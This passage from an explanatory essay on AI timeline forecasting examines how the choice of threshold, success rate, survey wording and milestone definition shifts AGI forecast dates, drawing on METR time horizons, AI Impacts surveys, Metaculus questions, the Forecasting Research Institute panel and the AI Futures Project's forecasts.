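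The shift between those two dates is more certain than either date, because researchers know the pace of progress better than the current level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, the same as the gap between a month-long task and a year-long one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The estimated pace could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have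 the data to check this.

### The success rate is a threshold too

A forecaster can also move the date by changing how often the AI has to succeed. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is 2.5 doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% would delay the forecast date by about 10 months, even though the tasks are the same.

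Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports a wider gap for GPT-6 Astra, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%. That gap is 3.4 doublings, or over 13 months at the same pace. The figures probably belong to an older model, since METR estimates 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and 12 hours is well below the work week reported for Astra.

METR's curve shows why the gap can be so large. The left side of the equation is zero at 50% success and ln 4, or about 1.39, at 80%. The two horizons are therefore 1.39 ÷ *β* doublings apart, and the gap between GPT-5's horizons gives a *β* of about 0.56. At 99% success the left side is 4.6, so the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon about eight doublings below its 50% horizon, at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

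An AI with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI got the same result every time it tried a task, compared with the 60% they would expect if each attempt were independent. To reach 80%, an AI therefore has to make fewer careless mistakes and also learn kinds of work that it now always fails at.

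The 80% horizons are also harder to estimate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are wrong by about a factor of ten, which would be 3.3 doublings, or roughly the difference between a month-long task and a year-long one.

### One horizon for each kind of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Because METR found similar exponential trends across domains, the date-shift formula can be used to estimate roughly how far a change of scope moves a forecast date.

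Scope can also shift from test tasks to a company's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are approximate because Naam had to convert the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability.

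| Change to the threshold | Doublings | Delay if *d* is 3.6 months | Delay if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a month-long task to a year-long one | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| From 50% to 80% success (GPT-5's gap) | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| From software to visual computer use (METR) | 5.3 to 6.6 | 19 to 24 months | 37 to 47 months |
| From benchmark tasks to company work (Naam) | 5.0 to 5.4 | 18 to 19 months | 35 to 38 months |

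The delays in the last row are probably too short. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, so forecasts for company work seem to need a longer doubling time as well as more doublings.

The formula can't give a date for work that AI never does successfully, because there is no horizon to start from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

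Multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty each time, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks they studied take people up to 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer ones will follow the same trend. The step from 167 to 2,000 hours is beyond that range, so the extra 14 months are an extrapolation.

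### If the pace changes

The formula also assumes the doubling time stays the same. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well, but the curves give different dates. Steady doubling gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, while a curve with accelerating growth gives July 2028 to March 2032.

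Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, moving the threshold from a month-long task to a year-long one adds about 14 months to the forecast. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the move adds about 10 months, and if each takes 10% more, it adds about 20. In these last two cases, the shift also depends on the current horizon, which determines how many doublings come before the first threshold and therefore how long the later ones take.

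There is some evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

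*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The post's title put the pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The Information reported the same pace in November, so the slowdown hadn't happened by then.

Faster progress makes a forecast date depend less on the choice of threshold. Two thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand are about ten doublings apart, which takes nearly six years at seven months per doubling but only three years at 3.6 months. This applies only to thresholds that depend on the same trend. If software improves faster and robots don't, the date when AI can do all remote work moves closer while the date when it can do all work stays the same, so the gap grows.

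### Evidence effect and definition effect

When a forecaster responds to new information and also changes the threshold, the revision to the forecast date combines two effects. The evidence effect is the part due to the new information, and the definition effect is the part due to the changed threshold.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will be able to do all work by 2060. A few years later, after a run of impressive models, the same forecaster expects AI to do all work by 2045 and all remote work by 2032. The forecast for all work moved 15 years earlier, which is the evidence effect. Switching the threshold to remote work takes off another 13 years, which is the definition effect. If headlines give only 2060 and 2032, AGI seems to have moved 28 years closer, and readers can't separate the two effects without the 2045 date. A forecaster who adopts a new threshold should therefore also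 update the forecast for the old one.

The split can depend on which change comes first in the calculation. Suppose the forecaster would originally have given 2050 for remote work.

| | All work | Remote work only |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2060 | 2050 |
| Later forecast | 2045 | 2032 |

If we change the threshold first, the definition effect is 10 years (2060 to 2050) and the evidence effect is 18 years (2050 to 2032). The total is still 28 years. Neither order is more correct, but usually we can only update the evidence first, because few forecasters publish dates for thresholds they haven't adopted yet. If all four dates are available, we can average the two orders, which gives 16.5 years for evidence and 11.5 for definition.

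In the date-shift formula, the order of the changes makes no difference if the forecaster learns only that AI's current horizon is longer than they thought, because both thresholds get closer by the same amount. The order can make a large difference if they learn that the doubling time is shorter. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours, and a forecaster lowers the threshold from a year-long task to a month-long one while cutting the doubling time from seven months to four. The wait falls by 31 months. The lower threshold accounts for 14 of those months if we change the doubling time first, and for 25 if we change the threshold first, so whether the revision is due mostly to evidence or mostly to the new definition depends on the order.

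Measurements of AI have the same problem when the test changes. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although METR estimated the two trends from mostly the same models. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and chance. It had tested 14 models on both sets of tasks, so readers could see that much of the apparent acceleration came from the test.

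### Scoring old forecasts

Lowering a threshold makes old forecasts look too late. Suppose AI can do all remote work in 2032, and people start calling that AGI. Someone who predicted AGI for 2045, meaning AI that can do all work, will seem to have been off by 13 years, even though what they predicted might still happen in 2045.

Raising a threshold makes old forecasts look too early. Suppose someone predicts that AI will complete half of all month-long software tasks by April 2027, and it does. If people have meanwhile decided that only an 80% success rate counts, the forecast will seem wrong by most of a year.

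These false errors also affect later forecasts. A forecaster who takes the first criticism seriously will start giving earlier dates for all work, even though nothing has shown that the old dates were too late.

The problem is worse if people choose the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a prediction of "AGI by the end of 2026" has four reasonable readings, each with a 30% chance of coming true. If the four were independent, the chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. A supporter could probably find a reading that came true, and a critic could almost certainly find one that failed. Real readings overlap, so both figures are too high, but each side can still pick the reading that suits it.

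The same selection can happen without anyone trying to win an argument, for example when researchers replace each test that AI passes with one it fails. The fairest way to score a forecast is against the threshold its author wrote down at the time, even if everyone now prefers another.

### Combining forecasts

Combining forecasts from people who use different thresholds can produce a date for an event that none of them had in mind. Suppose six people forecast when AGI will arrive. Three take AGI to mean AI that can do all remote work, and they answer 2031, 2032 and 2034. The other three take it to mean AI that can do all work, and they answer 2044, 2046 and 2050. The median is 2039, halfway between 2034 and 2044, but nobody expects either event that year.

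The combined median can also move when nobody has learned anything. If the person who answered 2046 starts taking "AGI" to mean AI that can do remote work and changes their answer to 2032, the median falls from 2039 to 2033. Anyone who sees only the medians will think forecasters now expect AGI six years sooner.

Keeping the original answers separate gives a median for each event, 2032 for remote work and 2046 for all work. It also shows that most of the apparent 19-year disagreement came from forecasters answering different questions. Real forecasters would agree less closely. Sarma and colleagues describe wide disagreement about timelines even among coworkers who have similar backgrounds and share the same definition and evidence.

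## What surveys and public forecasting questions show about wording

Survey researchers can measure how far wording moves a forecast date by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. The research group AI Impacts did this in its October 2023 survey, the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates. It invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15%, which is respectable for a survey of this size. It also explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about AI risk had little reason to answer more often than others.

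### Every task or every occupation

A random group of 1,714 people were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered the question about full automation of labor, defined as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

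AI Impacts had used the same two questions in 2016 and 2022. These are the years by which respondents as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Some of the 69-year gap comes from how Grace and colleagues calculated the dates. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities only for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them any date after 2073 is an extrapolation. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, which turns "probably never" into a very late date. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by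 a former AI Impacts employee, rounds 2116 to "maybe never". The dates for a 10% chance depend much less on the far end of the curve and are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before giving a date for full automation, the other group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. An earlier version of the paper also suggested that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

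Taken literally, most of these explanations imply a strange future. If physical work accounts for the gap, researchers expect robotics to need more than fifty extra years, even with help from AI that can already do all the thinking. If adoption accounts for it, they expect employers to keep paying people for half a century to do work that machines do better and for less. The instruction about disruption could produce such a large gap only if respondents expected a catastrophe that would set AI back by decades, and according to the post, most of them probably didn't read the questions that closely.

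The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation, because someone who has just predicted that the last occupation will be automated in 2090 can't sensibly predict that all occupations will be automated by 2060. The HLMI group had first answered questions about four tasks from a list of 39, many of which were expected much sooner, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song.

But the order of the questions can't explain everything. Respondents put the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks. One of those tasks, solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, was later than HLMI. So as a group, they expected machines to be better at every task before machines could replace a surgeon, and they said so before anyone asked them about the last occupation. The word "task" may also matter. People seem to imagine something short and well specified,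 which leaves out the vaguer responsibilities of a job. The post makes the same guess and suggests checking whether respondents who happened to get harder example tasks also gave later dates for HLMI.

The mathematics forecast has since turned out to be wrong. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, in 2026, when robots still often failed to screw in a light bulb. Respondents had expected these tasks in the opposite order, which matters a great deal for a threshold that is met only when AI can do the last task.

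A reader who wants a single date from the survey has to decide whether the two questions describe the same event. If they do, pooling the answers is reasonable and gives 2073. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also pools them, but suggests reporting a range, from 2048 to 2103. If the questions describe different events, 2073 doesn't forecast either one. Most people who cite the survey avoid the problem by mentioning only HLMI, so their readers don't learn that the same survey could also have been summarized as "researchers expect AGI by 2116".

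### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question while keeping the threshold the same. It gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each one. It gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for a year for each.

Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2057, 34 years ahead. Those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it at about 2040, 17 years ahead. Both groups had the same definition and evidence, so the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answer caused by an apparently unimportant feature of the question. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

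The seventeen-year gap between the two question forms is larger than the change in HLMI forecasts between any two of the surveys. If one pollster had asked for the probability of HLMI by set years in 2022, and another had asked for the year it would reach set probabilities in 2023, a reader could easily have concluded that timelines had shortened sharply. Grace and colleagues avoid this by combining answers to both forms in every survey, which is how they get their HLMI forecast of 2047.

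In a third approach, they asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median answer implied another 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This mildly supports the earlier date, although each person judged only one area, and AI could reach human level in many areas without being able to do everything.

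This evidence suggests that most respondents have no settled forecast before the survey and form one when asked, based partly on how the question is put. Their answers still have some value.

### Repeated wording as a control

If a question's wording stays the same between surveys, a new definition can't explain a change in the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

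Researchers' expected waits for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines by tasks, and for full automation, which it defines by occupations, both fell by about 35%. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. The drop in years was larger for occupations mostly because the original date was further away.

The wording stayed the same between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the pool of respondents changed. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022, receiving 738 responses, and from six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether the newcomers could account for the shift and found that their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two venues. So nearly all of the 13-year shift is probably an evidence effect, in the broad sense that people had seen new AI systems and heard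 new arguments about them.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. Researchers therefore changed their general view of AI much more than their expectations of what it would do next.

The next survey was from 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its result as "sooner than we thought", so forecasts were evidently still moving earlier. Even those answers are now old, because they predate AI passing any of the ARC-AGI tests.

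An older survey shows what happens without this control. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers collected in 2012 and 2013, when the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040. About three years later, AI Impacts asked about "HLMI" and got 2061. A plot of every published HLMI forecast would show the date moving 21 years further away during a period of rapid progress in AI, then falling back to 2047.

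Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to do most professions about as well as a typical person, while the later survey set a much higher bar. We'd expect a higher bar to produce later forecasts, as it did here, but we can't attribute the whole 21-year difference to the definition because the two surveys also reached different groups of people. Only the last three points belong on the same line.

### "Weakly general" AI on Metaculus

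Metaculus questions have written resolution criteria, which define how each question will be settled. This should remove most of the ambiguity that affects surveys. Two Metaculus questions have become standard references for AGI timelines, one about the first "weakly general AI system" and one about the first "general AI system".

To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass four tests:

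| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that could pass as human in typed conversation |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to |
| SAT mathematics | Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
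| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this 1980s Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |

A Winograd schema might be "The bag doesn't fit in the locker because it's too big", where "it" must mean the bag. The system must also be able to discuss what it's doing, such as by explaining its answer to an SAT problem. This requirement is meant to stop a developer from simply combining four specialist programs.

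Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. A strict judge could dispute whether the other requirements have been met. Language models easily get the required SAT score, but their developers train them on a large part of the internet and would struggle to show that it included fewer than ten SAT exams. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but somebody still has to decide whether that test was as hard as the prize's test would have been.

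Few people expected the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to be the last obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation test was the hardest of the four, because only it had an opponent trying to make the machine fail. This was sensible, since an examiner can adapt to a machine's weaknesses. But developers have put enormous effort into conversation and have little reason to care about the game.

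The game probably isn't beyond current models. GPT-6 Astra, in its better setup, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed. But the question is about a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the date also depends on whether anybody runs the test under the right conditions and publishes the result. A forecaster could be right about AI progress and still get this date wrong by a year.

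The forecast has moved in both directions. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market, recorded a Metaculus date of October 18, 2025, when it opened. By June 2026 the Metaculus date was June 23, 2028. By July it had moved about nine months earlier, to September 3, 2027. AI improved throughout, and the criteria stayed the same. The long slip most likely happened because forecasters had underestimated how hard the least interesting requirements would be to meet. One trader in that market bet against 2025 because of the Atari game and the rule about a single system.

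### The stronger question

The question about the first "general" system uses a harder set of tests. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also answer exam questions across a wide range of subjects, solve programming problems like those employers use in interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

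Current models should have little trouble with the exams and the programming. The model car is much harder, because robots are still unreliable at fine handling and the car has many small parts that have to go on in the right order.

In July 2026 the Metaculus date for the stronger question was November 8, 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Both questions were still open. These forecasts predate Astra's release in September, so the dates may already be too late.

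About 1,800 people had forecast the weaker question and 1,900 the stronger one, and many had presumably done both. The gap of three years and two months is therefore a fair estimate of how much time this crowd thinks the harder tests add. It is much smaller than the 69-year gap between two questions in the AI Impacts survey that were supposed to be about the same thing.

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts shortened from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for criteria that include robotics. Because the criteria were fixed in advance, this is good evidence that forecasters changed their minds, though some of the shift may come from different people joining the site.

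### From "weakly general" to "AGI"

Neither Metaculus title contains the term "AGI". Journalists and bloggers add it later, when they need a shorter name, and even on Metaculus a related question begins "After a (weak) AGI is created". A forecast about four tests then becomes "forecasters expect AGI by 2027". Most readers will apply their own idea of AGI, which probably doesn't include playing an Atari game, one of the four tests.

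This substitution can mislead in either direction. Suppose a company builds an AI that can run most of an accounting firm, but nobody tries it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question stays open, although many people would say that AGI had arrived. Now suppose a company further trains an ordinary language model on pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and that game. The result might meet the criteria as a single system without being any more general than the original model.

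Readers who know the criteria still disagree about whether they are good enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small play-money market on whether its creator will accept the first system to meet the harder criteria as AGI. Traders put the chance that the question would prove too weak at 76%. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop any really new abilities, might pass all the tests. The percentage is almost meaningless because so little is at stake, but the worry is reasonable, and ARC Prize had the same concern about its own games.

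Some authors have responded by writing new questions. One called an earlier definition out of date and replaced its separate tests with a single, tougher conversation. The AI must talk for at least two hours with judges who know how current AI systems tend to fail. This removes the Atari problem, since a judge can ask about anything that can come up in conversation. It also removes the robot, so the new question tests a narrower range of abilities, with more demanding judges.

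Metaculus kept the old questions open when it added the new one, so people can still score earlier forecasts against their original criteria and compare the dates.

### A panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

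The institute's definition of AGI specifies most of what OpenAI's charter leaves open. The AI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The institute asks how likely it is that more than half the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will if they do. It asks about agreement because nobody could test an AI on every task in every office job, as the definition would require. This question can be settled, but answering it means forecasting both AI progress and the opinions of a few hundred people. A panelist who expects AI to have the ability in 2035, followed by a long argument over whether it is AGI, should give a date later than 2035.

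The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both years assume agreement happens, so they leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. The overall chance of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is roughly 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. The estimate is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

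A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This compares AI with the best human rather than a very good professional. It also drops the cost limit and the requirement to do well in every occupation, so an AI that was very bad at architecture could meet the footnote's definition and fail the main one. Someone quoting "AGI by 2050" could be using either definition.

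An earlier question had a more serious problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expected vote share isn't a probability. One panelist might be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both could answer 23%, though the first is sure that "rapid" won't win a majority. The discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, records that critics pointed this out and the institute corrected its wording. Its AGI question avoids the problem by asking for a probability directly.

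The institute also asked the same people the same question twice, a stricter control than AI Impacts had. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the wording and the people stayed the same, these modest increases reflect a real change in opinion over nine months of news.

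On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that a majority of the panel would agree by 2039 that it exists. They apparently think AI could matter as much as farming before most of them would call it AGI, which is the possibility Karnofsky had in mind when he defined AI by its effects.

The panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened about a year later. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.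 These are good reasons to expect the panel's date for AGI to move earlier, even if the institute never changes the wording of its definition.

The expert panel's date for AGI is about twenty years later than the one on Metaculus. Scope can't explain this, because the panel's AGI needs no body and so should be easier to reach than a system that has to build a model car. Part of the reason is that the panel's AI has to outperform strong professionals in every office job and then win a vote, while the one on Metaculus only has to pass a short list of tests. The rest is probably a real difference of opinion about how fast AI is improving, which better wording won't remove.

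## How forecasters changed the milestones they predict

People who publish their own forecasts can switch to a better milestone whenever they like, unlike surveys that repeat their old questions. The AI Futures Project has switched its main milestone twice since April 2025. It has also published many of its earlier forecast dates, so readers can see how some of its forecasts changed while the definition stayed the same.

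### From coding to research

The group's best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The main forecasts behind it were for a superhuman coder (SC), as defined in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. With an SC, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

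In December 2025 the group switched from the Superhuman Coder (SC) milestone to the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, calls SC "somewhat stronger" than AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so the switch lowered the threshold slightly. In November 2026 the group's headline forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is harder than either. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines SAR and the milestones beyond it.

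| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Code like a much larger and faster team of the company's best engineers |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Automate AI research, choosing experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Beat the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
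| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### Dates for the same milestone

When the group introduced AC, it also ran its new model on the old SC milestone. With Lifland's settings, the old model had predicted SC in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. Both predictions used the same definition of SC, so a change in definition can't explain the delay of nearly five years.

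Most of this revision came from the forecasters correcting their own reasoning, rather than from new evidence or a changed definition. The group attributes about two years to a lower estimate of the speedup from AI before the milestone. It lowered that estimate partly because it had found a bug and an unnoticed assumption that software research never gets harder. Slower growth in computing and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing that experiments need. Revised settings added the remaining year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

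The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives earlier median forecasts for TED-AI, and *Q1 2026 timelines update* gives the changes made in April 2026.

| Median date | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Kokotajlo | Not yet a milestone | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| AC, Lifland | Not yet a milestone | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 |
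| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid 2029 |
| TED-AI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid 2033 |

In 2025 both forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Although they use the same definitions and model, their median dates for TED-AI were four years apart in January. When a reader pointed out in August that the two weren't converging, one forecaster replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

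### How far away Automated Coder is

In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one. That is a difference of 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace of one doubling every four months. His date for AC moved by about 18 months, so if growth is steady, the cut accounts for roughly a third of the change. Lifland's date moved about as far without such a cut. Both had also decided that time horizons were doubling faster than they previously thought.

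The group had never been sure which time horizon would correspond to AC. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AC would require a 100-year horizon. The two are about ten doublings apart, which is nearly three and a half years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

In August the group added a marker that it considers less ambiguous, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate *d*:

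*wait = d × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))*

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching AC would then take 5 × log₂(19) months, or about 21, which puts it in May 2028. The group's full model puts AC at an uplift of 32, but using that number would add less than four months.

The current uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from 1.04, in a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Those figures give waits of about 44 and 13 months. Researchers can narrow this wide range by measuring how fast engineers work, but no measurement could have settled whether Kokotajlo should require a month or a century.

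### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They estimated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November everyone who worked on the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The milestone hadn't changed, so the shift came mostly from new evidence. Someone who read only the headlines would have underestimated the shift, because the group had gone from predicting AC in 2028 to predicting SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027.

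The group's methods still give dates for SAR that are more than a year apart, even though they use the same definition. Its full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues are less consistent about TED-AI, which they give a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They describe it once as AI that can "automate all white-collar work" and once as AI that beats top experts at "virtually all tasks". But an AI could replace every accountant by being cheap and good enough, without being better than the best accountant. The second description would also cover physical work, such as plumbing, if "virtually all tasks" isn't limited to cognitive ones.

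Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about AI research and doesn't show how quickly SAR would lead to TED-AI. People who expect a long wait often think that step will be slow because AI will need data from other fields. The objection is good, and the group called its own conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". The evidence is therefore stronger for an early SAR than for an early TED-AI.

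Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. The AI Futures Project reserves the word for ASI, which is well beyond both. "Superintelligence in 2027" could therefore mean SAR, TED-AI or ASI.

Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its notes had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then. Allowing for the slowdown lowers the chance to 42% (0.7 × 60%), so SAR by the end of 2027 is no longer more likely than not.

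### One line through several milestones

The group's January post also plots Kokotajlo's median for "AGI" back to 2018, although the early points come from forecasts of other things.

| When | Plotted median | What Kokotajlo had forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of the "point of no return" by 2030 |
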